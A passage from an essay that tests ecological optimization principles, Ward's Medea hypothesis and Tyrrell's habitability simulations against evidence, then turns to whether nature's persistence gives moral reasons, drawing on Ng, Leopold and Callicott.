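Take two species of algae that both die at a rate of 0.2. Species A has a μ of 1.0 and a *K* of 1, so its R\* is 1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25 units of nutrient. Species B has a μ of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.2, so its R\* is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.10. Their net growth rates, after deaths, depend on how much nutrient is left:

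| Nutrient level | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.71 | +0.39 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 | 0 |

In fresh water with plenty of nutrient, A grows almost twice as fast as B and takes an early lead. As the algae multiply, they use up the nutrient. Below 1 unit, B grows faster. At 0.25 units, A can only hold steady, but B keeps growing and lowers the nutrient level to 0.10, where A dies out.

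Tests support the rule fairly well. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites an analysis in which about 75% of tests agreed with Tilman's theory, and a review in which 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, strongly supported it. *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* (2007) describes an 11-year experiment with prairie plants. Researchers first grew each species alone to find how little nitrate and light it needed, then planted eight pairs. In six pairs, one species needed less of both, and it always excluded the other. In the other two, one species needed less nitrate and the other less light, and they coexisted.

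In a larger test, Zhang and Becks (2025), in *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, measured how 12 species of algae grew alone and used this to predict the make-up of 960 mixed communities of two to six species. On an index that compares predicted with observed proportions, the predictions scored 83.4%, while randomly shuffled proportions scored 53.5%. No proposal about power, entropy or exergy has passed a test this demanding.

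Tilman's rule doesn't predict how much life there will be, because a species' R\* doesn't depend on how much tissue it makes from each unit of nutrient. If B made half as much as A, the total mass of algae would fall by about half when B took over. The rule doesn't favour variety either. Zhang and Becks calculated that only 8 of the 66 possible pairs of their algae could coexist stably when competing for nitrate and phosphorus.

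The winner under Tilman's rule also depends on conditions that the species don't set, such as the rate of grazing or mowing. If grazing or flushing raised both species' death rates above 0.5, A would have the lower R\* and would displace B.

### What competition minimizes, and when

In 1969 and 1970 the American ecologist Robert MacArthur showed that something similar holds for many species competing for many resources. In his model, the resources regrow by themselves and any of them can replace another as food. The competing populations always change in a direction that lowers a single quantity, *Q*, until it reaches its minimum. Ghedini and colleagues describe *Q* as the energy that a community wastes:

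Q = U + B

*U* stands for unused resources, and *B* for the energy that organisms lose to metabolism and death. Adding organisms lowers *U* but raises *B*, and competition ends at the best trade-off between the two.

Ghedini and colleagues tested this on 20 small communities of marine phytoplankton, each starting with the same six species. They kept out predators and newcomers so that the cultures would meet the theory's assumptions, and measured the wasted energy every week for ten weeks. Older communities wasted less than younger ones, as the theory predicts, but the waste didn't fall steadily, which MacArthur's mathematics requires it to do.

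Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, extended MacArthur's result to a wider range of models by looking at the environment instead of the populations. In their version, a community that no available species can invade changes its surroundings as little as possible from the state they would be in without it. The condition is that no available species could still grow. In MacArthur's own model, the change has the size

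d = ½ Σ w(r/K)(R − K)²

*R* is the level of a resource, *K* now stands for its level when nothing eats it, *r* is how fast it regrows and *w* is its food value. The sum (Σ) runs over all the resources.

This "minimum" change can be large. Suppose that without any algae, the water would contain 10 units of nutrient. Species B can grow at any level above 0.10, so the condition rules those levels out. The permitted level closest to 10 is therefore 0.10, which means the smallest permitted change removes 99% of the nutrient. Tilman's rule gives the same answer. With A alone, the level would have stopped at 0.25. Each successful invader adds a further restriction, so the change to the environment can only grow as new species establish themselves.

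Such a quantity exists only if the species affect one another symmetrically. Adding some of species *i* must change the growth of species *j* by as much as adding the same amount of *j* changes the growth of *i*. In symbols, with *g* for growth rate and *N* for abundance,

∂gᵢ/∂(aⱼNⱼ) = ∂gⱼ/∂(aᵢNᵢ)

The *a*'s are positive conversion factors, because it matters whether one counts individuals or weighs them. The condition holds if some choice of these factors makes the two sides equal.

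Many ordinary relationships in nature are asymmetrical. In cross-feeding, one microbe lives on another's waste and may give nothing in return. Plants that need nitrogen, phosphorus and water together also break the symmetry, because they use up nutrients that aren't limiting their own growth.

Predation makes symmetry impossible if foxes and rabbits both count as members of the community, since more rabbits help foxes and more foxes harm rabbits. No positive conversion factor can make a gain equal a loss. MacArthur instead treated predators as something that competing prey species have to avoid. Marsland and colleagues show that symmetry can then survive, but only if prey that need more food to produce each new individual are also proportionally more nourishing to the predators. Predation can also upset the result, as it did in Meysman and Bruers's model. The omnivore needed far more dead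 matter than the bacteria did, so by Tilman's rule it should have lost, but it won by eating its competitors.

Cycles are evidence against any such quantity. Suppose three species take turns dominating a pond, which then returns to its original state. The quantity must also return to its original value, so it can't have fallen at every step. Marsland and colleagues point out that where their principle holds, a community's make-up can't cycle or change chaotically.

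The researchers can also extend the principle to asymmetrical communities. In cross-feeding, for instance, they treat the microbes' waste as if it were part of the outside supply. The size of that extra supply depends on the final populations, so they have to find the minimum and the quantity being minimized together, by repeated approximation. This is useful for computing, but it no longer meets the requirement to name the quantity in advance.

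### A lake full of algae

If these quantities measure ecosystem health, they should be higher in healthy ecosystems than in damaged ones. A lake polluted with fertilizer or sewage is a good test. The extra phosphorus and nitrogen feed dense blooms of algae, which shade out the plants on the lake bed. When the algae die, microbes decompose them and use up oxygen, which can kill fish. Such a lake, which ecologists call eutrophic, is often more productive than before and has fewer species.

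The green lake does better on power because it captures more energy through photosynthesis. Its entropy production will usually rise too, because there is more organic matter to break down. Ascendency can also rise, and Ulanowicz described eutrophication as a rise in ascendency that occurs because greater flow outweighs a loss of organization.

Eco-exergy could rate either lake as healthier, depending on the weights chosen for each group of organisms. Suppose the clear lake has 10 grams of plants and algae and 1 gram of fish per cubic metre, and the green lake has 40 grams of algae and half a gram of fish. If plants and algae have a weight of 20 and fish 500, the clear lake scores 700 and the green lake 1,050. If the weight for fish is 2,000 instead, the clear lake scores 2,200 and the green lake 1,800.

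The perturbation principle doesn't distinguish between the lakes, because it measures change from whatever the outside supply would produce, and the fertilizer is part of that supply. If the symmetry condition holds, the algae in each lake are at the minimum for that lake.

MacArthur's wasted energy is a more promising candidate. Ghedini and colleagues suggest that nutrient pollution may keep communities near their early stages, when they produce biomass quickly but may not use energy efficiently. A measure of efficiency could therefore favour the clear lake. But they note that a long-established forest may be very efficient and have relatively few species, so efficiency isn't a reliable measure of diversity either.

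### An optimum without a purpose

Where an optimum exists, it is useful for prediction. R\* lets an ecologist forecast which of two algae will survive, and the perturbation principle can identify which of two snapshots of a community came first. Neither explains why the algae take up nutrients, which they do because ancestors that fed well left more descendants. The low nutrient level they leave behind is a by-product. Hall and McWhirter similarly argue that selection favours organisms that capture energy they can use to survive and reproduce, and that the entropy they produce is incidental.

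An optimum also provides no standard for judging whether a system has failed. If someone flushes the lake every week and the nutrient never falls to 0.10, the water isn't malfunctioning, and it isn't obvious that anything in it is worse off.

Lifeless things can fit the same mathematical descriptions. *Phytoplankton Temporal Strategies Increase Entropy Production in a Marine Food Web Model* notes that the principle of maximum entropy production makes no distinction between living and non-living systems, and Boyle points out that a flame produces entropy too. Han and colleagues put silver particles in two vials of alcohol and connected both to one electrical supply. The particles can link into chains that conduct electricity, but usually only one vial developed them. Its chains lowered the voltage across both vials, leaving too little for chains to form in the other, much as species B lowers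 the nutrient below what A needs. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that selection operates throughout physics. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the silver wanted this outcome or that anyone should help it.

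## Does the geological record show life protecting or wrecking its own conditions?

A community of algae can push a nutrient to its lowest possible level without making the Earth any safer for algae, so whether life as a whole has protected its own conditions is a separate question. Geologists can study it directly because organisms have transformed the air and the sea several times. The American palaeontologist Peter Ward studied the consequences and concluded that life tends to damage the conditions it depends on, the opposite of what Gaia's defenders claim.

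### Ward's Medea hypothesis

In *The Medea Hypothesis*, Ward (2009) argues that life tends to damage the conditions for its own survival. He named the hypothesis after Medea, who in Greek myth kills her two children to take revenge on their father. Ward told the University of Washington, where he was a professor, that "there's no Gaia", just "dumb, blind life". He argues that the ability to evolve, which many people regard as the source of life's success, is also the source of its "suicidalness". Selection favours organisms that do well now, even if their waste later ruins conditions for life, as it did for the soil bacteria that died in their own acid.

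His evidence is a series of disasters that followed evolutionary successes. He says organisms that made oxygen brought on ice ages twice by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The first animals wiped out most stromatolites, the layered mats of microbes that grew along the shores, and greatly reduced the total mass of living things. The first forests broke up rock with their roots, which removed more carbon dioxide and began an ice age that lasted 90 million years.

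Ward also counts 15 mass extinctions and blames an impact from space for only one, the one that killed the dinosaurs. The abstract of a talk by Ward attributes the other 14 to "life itself", but the University of Washington's article attributes them to the Earth's own processes, which would include volcanoes. The difference matters because an episode supports the Medea hypothesis only if life caused it. The episode must also have made the planet worse for life in general, not just for the organisms that lost out.

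### Oxygen and the first great ice ages

Cyanobacteria were the first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis. According to Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, they probably made significant amounts by 2.7 billion years ago, and some may have done so by 3 billion years ago. Little of it built up in the air at first, because volcanic gases and other substances reacted with it. Between about 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, oxygen rose to perhaps a tenth of its present level. During this Great Oxidation, ice sheets repeatedly covered much of the planet and at times came close to the equator.

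Methane may connect the two events. Before the Great Oxidation, microbes living on hydrogen released methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. With no oxygen to destroy it, a methane molecule lasted 1,000 to 10,000 years, compared with about ten years today. Once oxygen built up, the methane would have disappeared quickly, and Earth would have lost some of its greenhouse warming when the sun was much fainter than it is now.

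For this to be right, oxygen must have risen before the ice advanced. Geologists can check the order with sulphur. When sunlight breaks up sulphur dioxide in air without oxygen, it leaves an unusual mix of sulphur isotopes (atoms of different mass) in the sediments below. The pattern disappears once oxygen exceeds somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of its present level. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, report that it is already missing from rocks in northern Europe that lie beneath the oldest glacial deposits, which formed about 2.43 billion years ago. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, also concludes that oxygen came first. (This is Andrew Watson, who designed Daisyworld with Lovelock.)

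But the pattern came back before the next glaciation, so oxygen must have fallen again. It rose once more after the second and third glaciations. Geologists disagree about whether it rose permanently about 2.32 or about 2.2 billion years ago.

The amount of warmth the planet could have lost is less certain. Kasting and Ji estimate that methane made up 100 to 1,000 parts per million of the air in the early Archean, the aeon that began 3.8 billion years ago, compared with about 1.8 today. They think this methane warmed the planet by 6 to 12 °C, though carbon dioxide was probably the main control on the climate even then.

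That estimate applies to the time before photosynthesis. In two other models that Kasting and Ji discuss, methane had fallen to about one part per million by the start of the Great Oxidation, so losing the rest would have caused almost no cooling. Kasting and Ji reply that oxygen stayed close to the patches of sea and the microbial mats that produced it, so microbes elsewhere could have kept making methane. They add that the sulphur pattern requires air rich in methane or hydrogen.

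A loss of 6 to 12 °C is more likely to freeze a planet if it is sudden. Sauterey, Charnay and colleagues (2020), in *Co-evolution of primitive methane-cycling ecosystems and early Earth's atmosphere and climate*, modelled a still earlier world, before photosynthesis. In the model, microbes that made methane from hydrogen warmed the planet by 7 to 17 °C within about a million years. Over tens of millions of years, the warmth sped up the chemical reactions that remove carbon dioxide, which cancelled most of the gain and left the planet, on average, only 4 °C warmer than it would have been without life. Then other microbes evolved that consumed methane. If they appeared after carbon dioxide had fallen, the planet was suddenly short of both gases and could freeze over for a time. The arrival of oxygen could have had the same effect.

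Ward blames the loss of carbon dioxide instead. Kasting and Ji prefer the methane explanation because severe glaciations coincided with rising oxygen twice, during the Great Oxidation and again between 800 and 600 million years ago. They see no reason why carbon dioxide should fall when oxygen rises. But both could happen when sediment buries dead organisms before they decay, because more oxygen then stays in the air and less carbon dioxide returns to it. Either way, Kasting and Ji come close to Ward's conclusion, writing that life's influence on the climate may have been "generally destabilizing".

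Life did little to end the ice either. On a frozen planet, rock weathering almost stops while volcanoes go on releasing carbon dioxide, until the greenhouse effect melts the ice. In a model by Harada and colleagues, the planet then stayed hot for about 100,000 years, at around 57 °C in the most extreme case. The heat sped up weathering, which sent phosphorus to the sea and fed photosynthesis. The burial of organic matter then raised oxygen over the next one to ten million years.

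Harada and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different settings, and 1,945 runs roughly matched the sulphur record that followed the third glaciation. About 97% of those started with more than 0.2 atmospheres of carbon dioxide, over twice the level at which the model normally settles. A planet would need about that much carbon dioxide to escape from near-total ice, so they think ice covered nearly the whole Earth during the third glaciation.

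Whether the oxygen lasted depended on the supply of substances from the Earth's interior that react with it. When the modellers set this supply high, oxygen fell back to its old level within tens of millions of years, as it seems to have done after the first glaciation, but when they cut the supply to a quarter of that, oxygen stayed high.

Life was therefore a necessary cause of the Great Oxidation and probably of the first ice age, though geology strongly affected when they happened. It is harder to say whether the change was bad for life in general, since oxygen poisoned some microbes and helped the organisms that breathe it.

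### Forests and airless seas

About 372 million years ago, in the Late Devonian, roughly 80% of marine animals went extinct. The losses came in two main pulses and were worst on reefs in warm, shallow seas. Large areas of the sea floor lost their oxygen, and tropical waters cooled by more than 5 °C.

Corlett, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping amorphous SiO2 in Devonian shales*, describe how the spread of forests in the Devonian might have harmed the sea. In their account, deeper roots and decaying plants made the soil more acidic, which released phosphorus from the rock. Rivers carried the phosphorus to the sea, where it fertilized blooms of plankton whose decay used up the oxygen. Much of the plankton was buried, which took carbon out of circulation and cooled the climate. Lake sediments from Greenland and northern Scotland suggest that the land was losing phosphorus, as this account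 requires.

The process could also have reinforced itself, because mud that loses its oxygen releases stored phosphorus into the water, where it can feed another bloom.

*Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change* (Dodd, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the first direct record of phosphorus in the Devonian sea. Limestone takes up phosphate in proportion to the amount in seawater, and the team sampled it in Western Australia, South China and Nevada. Phosphorus began to rise before the first extinction pulse and peaked just before the second. Uranium isotopes, which indicate how much of the sea floor lacked oxygen, changed in step with phosphorus.

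So far, this fits the hypothesis well. But phosphorus then fell and peaked again after the second pulse. Although the seas lost oxygen once more, no extinction followed. Dodd and colleagues suggest that this later surge delayed the recovery. If so, too much phosphorus can deplete the sea's oxygen without causing a mass extinction.

They also studied the Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago. Its first pulse came when phosphorus was low, and its second coincided with a surge in phosphorus. That surge happened roughly 50 million years before the earliest known forests, so a burst of phosphorus could evidently reach the sea without trees, though smaller plants may already have been growing on land.

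Dodd and colleagues then used a computer model to show that surges of phosphorus could have starved the seas of oxygen and cooled the climate. They supplied the surges as an input, so the model can't show where the phosphorus came from. It produced 5 °C of cooling only in runs where carbon isotopes shifted by up to 18 parts per thousand, whereas the shift in most of the Devonian rocks is 3 to 5. They suspect the model's climate responds too weakly to carbon dioxide.

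Some researchers had proposed that forest fires harmed the sea by loosening nutrients, which rivers then carried into it. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian*, tested this in Tennessee by sampling shale at one-centimetre intervals through the layers formed during the extinction. The lowest 14 centimetres have the strongest signs of oxygen-free water, but no increase in the compounds that fires produce. In the next 26 centimetres, the fire compounds increase rapidly while the signs of oxygen-free water fade.

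The fires therefore came afterwards. Lu and colleagues think that burying so much plankton raised the air's oxygen content from about 17% to as much as 20%. That would have increased the probability of burning from under 20% to over 70%. Their result is evidence against forests damaging the sea through fire, but not through their roots.

Volcanoes are the main rival explanation, since large eruptions could also have increased the flow of nutrients to the sea. Several volcanic regions were active at about the right time, including the Viluy Traps in Siberia. In the Tennessee shale, Lu and colleagues found raised levels of mercury, which volcanoes emit, and of coronene, which forms in very hot fires, such as those lava can start. They call the mercury evidence tentative because they measured mercury in fewer samples, and it can also come from eroded soil or collect in oxygen-free mud. Both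 signals were high when the fires began, after conditions in the water had been at their worst. That timing fits their suggestion that lava started some of the fires, but it is rather late to explain why the sea lost its oxygen.

Timing is also a problem for the forest explanation. Trees had been spreading for more than 20 million years, while the surges of phosphorus were brief. In East Greenland, the deep-rooted tree *Archaeopteris* kept becoming more common during and after the crisis. A gradual change on land could still have had a sudden effect at sea if it crossed some threshold, but that would need separate evidence. Plankton and microbes probably used up the oxygen, but it is still uncertain whether living things or volcanoes triggered this.

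### Ward's other examples

Volcanoes also start the process that Ward blames for most mass extinctions and calls "life killing itself off." *Scientific American*'s *Paleontologist Peter Ward's "Medea hypothesis"* summarizes his lecture on it. Volcanic carbon dioxide warms the planet until the poles are nearly as warm as the tropics, and the oceans stop mixing. The deep water loses its oxygen, and bacteria there produce hydrogen sulphide, which poisons animals and damages the ozone layer.

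The end-Permian extinction, the largest known, coincided with enormous eruptions in Siberia about 252 million years ago. Even if Ward is right that bacteria did some of the killing by releasing hydrogen sulfide, they didn't start the extinction, since a lifeless planet would have had the same eruptions and much of the same warming.

Life clearly caused the stromatolites' decline, because animals ate or disturbed the microbial mats. But the planet didn't become less habitable. It came to support more complex organisms and, if Ward is right, a smaller total mass of life. Calling that change a decline in habitability assumes that mass matters more than variety or complexity.

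It is harder to tell whether life caused the severe glaciations of about 715 and 635 million years ago. Watson describes a biological explanation, in which fungi and lichens colonized the land and sped up weathering, and a geological one, in which a supercontinent broke up and exposed fresh rock in the wet tropics. Researchers haven't settled on either.

Ward's last example is a future fall in carbon dioxide, which he expects to reach 10 parts per million eventually, too little for any plant. Oxygen would then drop to 1% of the air within 20 million years. Life would speed up the fall in carbon dioxide by helping to weather rock, but a brightening sun would drive it in any case. Ward thinks only human engineering can prevent it, and calls people perhaps the only truly Gaian force.

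### The Gaian reply

Defenders of Gaia can accept most of these episodes. They can point out that none sterilized the planet and that life always recovered, often with more complex organisms than before.

Some go further and argue that the disasters helped. In *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, Arthur and Nicholson (2023) added temperature to the Tangled Nature Model, their simulation of evolving species that help and harm each other. Each species is equally likely to warm or cool the world slightly. In one experiment, the world without life was too hot for the species to do well. Life died out completely in about 9% of the 1,000 runs. Among the rest, the share with a comfortable temperature rose over time.

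The improvement came through collapses, as in the earlier version of the model. Each new group of dominant species was as likely to warm the world as to cool it, but those that warmed it stayed small and soon collapsed, while those that cooled it grew large and lasted. Arthur and Nicholson therefore suggest that a "near death experience" can be good for a biosphere, as long as some life survives.

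Watson makes a related suggestion about real ice ages. Animals require extensive cooperation between cells, most of which give up reproducing. Severe ice could have confined life to small, isolated refuges, where cooperative groups could develop without cheats moving in from outside. The first large animals appeared soon after the glaciations that ended about 580 million years ago. This timing fits the suggestion, but it is weak evidence because the sequence happened only once.

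The geological record can test this reply only through the claim that regulation improved. If it did, disturbances of the same size should do less damage as the planet gets older. Life's survival is not a test, because if life had been wiped out, no one would be here to study the rocks. Its recovery from past disturbances is not a test either, because any planet with living observers must have recovered from whatever happened to it.

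The record gives this claim little support. The glaciations of 715 and 635 million years ago occurred roughly 1.7 billion years after the first ones, and the ice again reached close to the equator. The Earth has had no glaciation as severe since, which is encouraging, but two clusters are too few to establish a trend.

Ward has a similar problem in the other direction. Life has lasted for more than three billion years, but he can always reply that the end hasn't come yet. He does devote a chapter to the total mass of life through time as a test. But if that mass is falling, researchers still have to separate life's contribution to the decline from the sun's.

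### How much was luck?

Suppose life starts on a million planets, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying habitable long enough for intelligent life to evolve. About 100 will. Geologists on those planets will find an unbroken history of life going back billions of years, and many will conclude that something must have been protecting it. Geologists on a planet that had reliable protection would find the same history. This bias is called observer selection. Observers can exist only where life has survived long enough to produce them, so they can't infer from that survival alone how likely it was.

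The record is still partly informative despite observer selection, because observers need an unbroken history but not obviously a calm one. We should expect to find more narrow escapes if the Earth survived mainly by luck than if it had a powerful thermostat. The British oceanographer Toby Tyrrell counts the near-global glaciations as narrow escapes and thinks they support a role for chance. His argument would be weaker if Watson is right that severe ice helped animals to evolve, because observers would then be more likely to find narrow escapes in their past whatever the odds of survival had been.

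*Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell, 2020) begins with how easily Earth could have become uninhabitable. If its surface lost carbon 25% faster than it gained it, the oceans could freeze within a few million years; with the reverse imbalance, they could boil away within tens of millions. Many researchers infer from Earth's long habitability that strong stabilizing feedbacks must have operated throughout. Tyrrell doubts that life provides them. He writes that the Gaia hypothesis lacks a clear mechanism and conflicts with recent evidence. He also doubts that silicate weathering provides them, because it doesn't seem to have slowed the way a thermostat would need it to as the climate cooled over the past 66 million years.

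To separate luck from feedback, Tyrrell simulated 100,000 imaginary planets. Each has a single variable, its surface temperature *T*, which changes according to

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

The function *f(T)* gives the rate at which all the planet's feedbacks together tend to warm or cool it at each temperature. Tyrrell built it by choosing between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60 °C, assigning each a random rate of warming or cooling, and joining them with straight lines. By chance, some planets end up with a thermostat-like feedback around one or more temperatures. The number φ is also random and represents slow changes such as a brightening star.

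Random shocks represent events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. Over three billion years, a planet gets an average of about 12,000 small shocks of around 2 °C, 220 medium ones of around 8 °C, and two or three large ones of around 32 °C. A planet counts as failed if its temperature goes below −10 °C or above 60 °C. Tyrrell simulated each planet 100 times, with the same feedbacks but a new starting temperature and new shocks.

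Only 1.45% of the ten million runs stayed habitable throughout. If luck alone had mattered, every planet would have had that same chance in each run, and 1 − 0.9855¹⁰⁰, or about 77%, would have succeeded at least once. If feedbacks alone had mattered, 1.45% of the planets would have succeeded every time and the others never. The simulation gave neither result:

| | Planets that succeeded at least once | Planets that succeeded all 100 times |
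|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | about 77,000 | none |
| Feedbacks alone | about 1,450 | about 1,450 |
| Simulation | 8,710 | 1 |

Most of the planets that ever succeeded, about 4,500 of them, did so in fewer than 10 runs out of 100, according to the University of Southampton's *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life* (2020).

The planets most comparable to Earth are those that had already survived one run. On average, they had a 39% chance of surviving a second, about 27 times the chance of a planet picked at random, so survival was good evidence that a planet had helpful feedbacks. But a planet with a past as successful as Earth's would still have failed 61% of the time if its history had run again with different luck.

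These percentages depend on Tyrrell's assumptions. He gave planets no overall tendency towards stability or instability. Real planets have both stabilizing and destabilizing feedbacks, since a hotter planet radiates more heat, while melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The model tracks only temperature and has no refuges where life could survive a bad period. It doesn't represent life separately, so any effect of life must be part of the random feedbacks. In the main version, those feedbacks never change, so the model can't show the gradual improvement that Arthur and Nicholson describe.

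Tyrrell tried 37 variations, including a bias towards stability, a wider range of survivable temperatures, and feedbacks that changed at random during a run. The success rates differed greatly, but both luck and feedback mattered every time. This consistency is some evidence that the result is robust, but only limited evidence, because a model that combines random feedbacks with random shocks is very likely to give a mixed result. Tyrrell has shown that the Earth's long history doesn't require a reliable thermostat, but not how reliable the Earth's actual feedbacks were or whether life improved them.

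### What other planets could settle

The best way to avoid observer selection is to study planets where life didn't have to survive for us to exist. Our galaxy has billions of small, rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars, and astronomers should be able to search the atmospheres of some of them for signs of life within the next few decades.

Tyrrell predicts that most planets that at first look like twins of the Earth will prove uninhabitable, because they started with similar prospects but were less lucky. Arthur and Nicholson are more hopeful, and expect inhabited planets to be common where conditions would suit life even without life's influence, and to exist well outside that range too. Astronomers usually define the habitable zone as the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. If life can warm a cold planet or cool a hot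 one, the zone should be wider for planets that already have life.

Arthur and Nicholson simulated this by running their model, which was designed to study Gaia, at a range of background temperatures, 1,000 times each, with and without the species' effect on temperature. Far from the ideal temperature, large populations were much more common when life could alter the climate, but some life survived in roughly the same proportion of runs either way. At the ideal temperature, populations were larger when life had no influence on the climate.

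Astronomers are more likely to find the larger populations, because a few microbes surviving underground probably wouldn't change a planet's air enough for a telescope to detect. A survey would therefore miss many biospheres that are barely surviving and make life look more successful than it is.

A survey that found few inhabited planets would also be hard to interpret, because life may rarely begin, or may begin and then stay simple. Watson uses a model in which intelligent life requires *n* very unlikely evolutionary steps, one after another. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, and the average time of step number *m* is

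t = m × H / (n + 1)

where *H* is how long the planet stays suitable for complex life. If *H* is 5.5 billion years for the Earth, humans appeared about 82% of the way through. Three steps would put the last one at 75% on average, and four would put it at 80%. Watson then allows for long delays, such as the one between the first oxygen-making microbes and the Great Oxidation, and this reduces his estimate to two or three steps.

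One of those steps may be oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which evolved only once on Earth. Watson therefore predicts that astronomers may find planets with air like that of the Archean Earth, but probably none with air like ours. If he is right, a lack of oxygen-rich planets would not mean that the climates of other planets had failed. To support Tyrrell's forecast, astronomers would need to find planets that were once habitable and then froze or overheated, as Mars seems to have frozen.

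Finding many inhabited planets like Earth would count against Tyrrell's forecast, but it wouldn't prove that life regulates planets, because the weathering of rock by rain could have kept them all habitable. Arthur and Nicholson therefore recommend looking outside the ordinary habitable zone, where a planet without life should be too hot or too cold. Flourishing life there would be strong evidence for Gaia. But they say that finding a planet whose life has pushed it towards bad conditions would also be compatible with Gaia, since such a planet might still recover. To make their forecast falsifiable, they would have to say in advance how many inhabited planets they expect outside the zone, and how many empty ones would change their minds.

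## Would what nature sustains be worth sustaining for its own sake?

Even if Doolittle is right that selection by survival has given the biosphere a real tendency to persist, it isn't obvious that anyone should help it persist. Malaria parasites also tend to persist, and there is much better evidence that selection gave them that tendency, yet health workers try to eliminate them. People who want to protect a forest but not a parasite must care about something besides persistence.

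### An island with goats

Life on Earth met the standard of persistence for most of its history without any animals, and it would meet it again if it returned to microbial mats. The economist Ng writes in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) that the most complex organism 1.5 billion years ago was probably not much more complex than an amoeba.

People who talk about sustaining nature may instead want to preserve its diversity, its stability, its productivity or the welfare of its animals, and these goals can conflict. Imagine an island where escaped farm goats are eating the last specimens of a rare plant. Someone who cares most about diversity will shoot the goats, while someone who wants stability may leave them alone if the grazed land has settled into a steady state. Someone who wants productivity might spread fertilizer, which makes plants grow faster but often reduces the number of species.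 Someone who cares about the goats' welfare will ask whether they are hungry and how they would die. The goal of persistence doesn't help choose between these responses, because the island's microbes will survive in any case.

Ng uses invented numbers to show how growth and welfare can conflict. Suppose each adult in a population has ten young, of which three survive to breed. Each survivor has a lifetime welfare of +2, and each of the others has −1. The total for the ten is 3 × 2 − 7, or −1, and the population trebles every generation, along with its net suffering. If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3, or +1, and the population would double. Natural selection favours having ten young because more of them survive. Ng adds that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates wouldn't make the populations smaller in the long run.

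Anyone who wanted an AI to sustain nature would have to choose between these goals. If nature tended to persist, that would at most be a reason to choose persistence.

### Getting from "is" to "ought"

Even that support is incomplete. According to Hume's law, facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Ng gives the example of engineers who find that a bridge would be sound and cost less than a certain sum. Their finding is a reason to build the bridge only if someone has already decided that a sound bridge is worth that much. Similarly, "the biosphere tends to persist" implies "people should help it persist" only with a further premise about what is good.

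After thinking about parasites, or the many young animals that starve, few people could accept that whatever nature tends to do is good. George Williams, whose principle about selection and adaptation Doolittle quotes, took nearly the opposite view. *Disvalues in Nature* quotes him as writing, "What is, in the biological world, normally ought not."

Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems or the biosphere matter morally in their own right, not only for the sake of their members. Its main defenders argue from what nature sustains to what is worth sustaining without assuming that nature is always good, and their arguments have different weaknesses.

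### The land ethic

Many conservationists take their ethics from the American forester Aldo Leopold. Leopold (1949) wanted each person to stop acting as a conqueror of the land and become a "plain member and citizen" of a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals. In *The Land Ethic*, he estimated that people could sell, eat or otherwise profit from no more than 5% of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin, but he thought the rest were "entitled to continuance" anyway. In his best-known maxim, he judged actions right or wrong by whether they help to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

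The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott has done the most to turn this into a theory. *Animal Liberation* (1980) takes the good of the biotic community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong. On this view, hunting deer can be a duty where there are too many of them, and some bacteria may deserve more respect than dogs because they do more for the "economy of nature". Callicott also considered it acceptable to remove beavers, despite their intelligence, if their dams were silting up a clear stream and harming its fish, insects and birds.

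Callicott connects fact to value in a later essay, *The land ethic*, which starts with Darwin's account of how morality evolved. Early humans survived better in groups, and groups held together only if their members refrained from murder, robbery and treachery. Affection between parents and children therefore spread to other relatives, then to tribes and eventually to nations. Hume had already argued that people care about the good of society as such, which Callicott compares to patriotism, a feeling for a country and not just for each of its citizens. Ecology shows that people also belong to a community of soils, waters, plants and animals, and Callicott expects that people who understand this will extend their loyalty to it.

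The argument depends mainly on the premise that people have duties to the communities they belong to. If that is true, the biosphere's tendency to persist hardly matters, because people would have duties to a bog whether it was robust or about to dry out, and probably more urgent ones if it was drying out.

However, explaining why people have a feeling doesn't show that they ought to have it. Callicott quotes Darwin's remark that some tribes thought it worse to marry a girl of their own tribe than to kill one from another. Tribal loyalty produced that attitude too, and nobody now defends it for that reason. An ecosystem also may not be the kind of community Darwin meant. In his account, members owe each other restraint because the group would fall apart without it. Callicott accepts that the members of an ecosystem live by eating each other, and concludes that killing them isn't wrong in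 itself. But this removes the mutual restraint that explained why communities create duties.

Callicott has also revised Leopold's maxim, because ecologists no longer think that undisturbed nature stays in balance. In the new version, an action is right when it disturbs the biotic community only at "normal spatial and temporal scales". Species have always gone extinct, for example, but today's rate is far above normal. Tornadoes flatten small, scattered patches of forest, whereas industrial forestry clears large areas again and again.

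This makes the maxim more precise, but it also turns what has usually happened into the standard for what should happen. The microbes that filled the air with oxygen disturbed life on a huge scale. If they had been able to choose and had followed the revised maxim, they would have stopped, and animals that breathe oxygen might never have evolved. Following the maxim protects the community that exists now, but the maxim gives no reason to think that community is better than whatever might replace it.

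### Valuing the process

Callicott thinks that nothing has value unless someone values it. The philosopher Holmes Rolston disagrees. His *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?* (1982) disputes the idea that value in nature is only a human response. In *Værdi i Nature og Værdiens Natur* (1997), he writes that animals value their own lives, plants have vital needs, and each species is a form of life defended over generations. He considers ecosystems "able to generate value" because they produce and support all of these.

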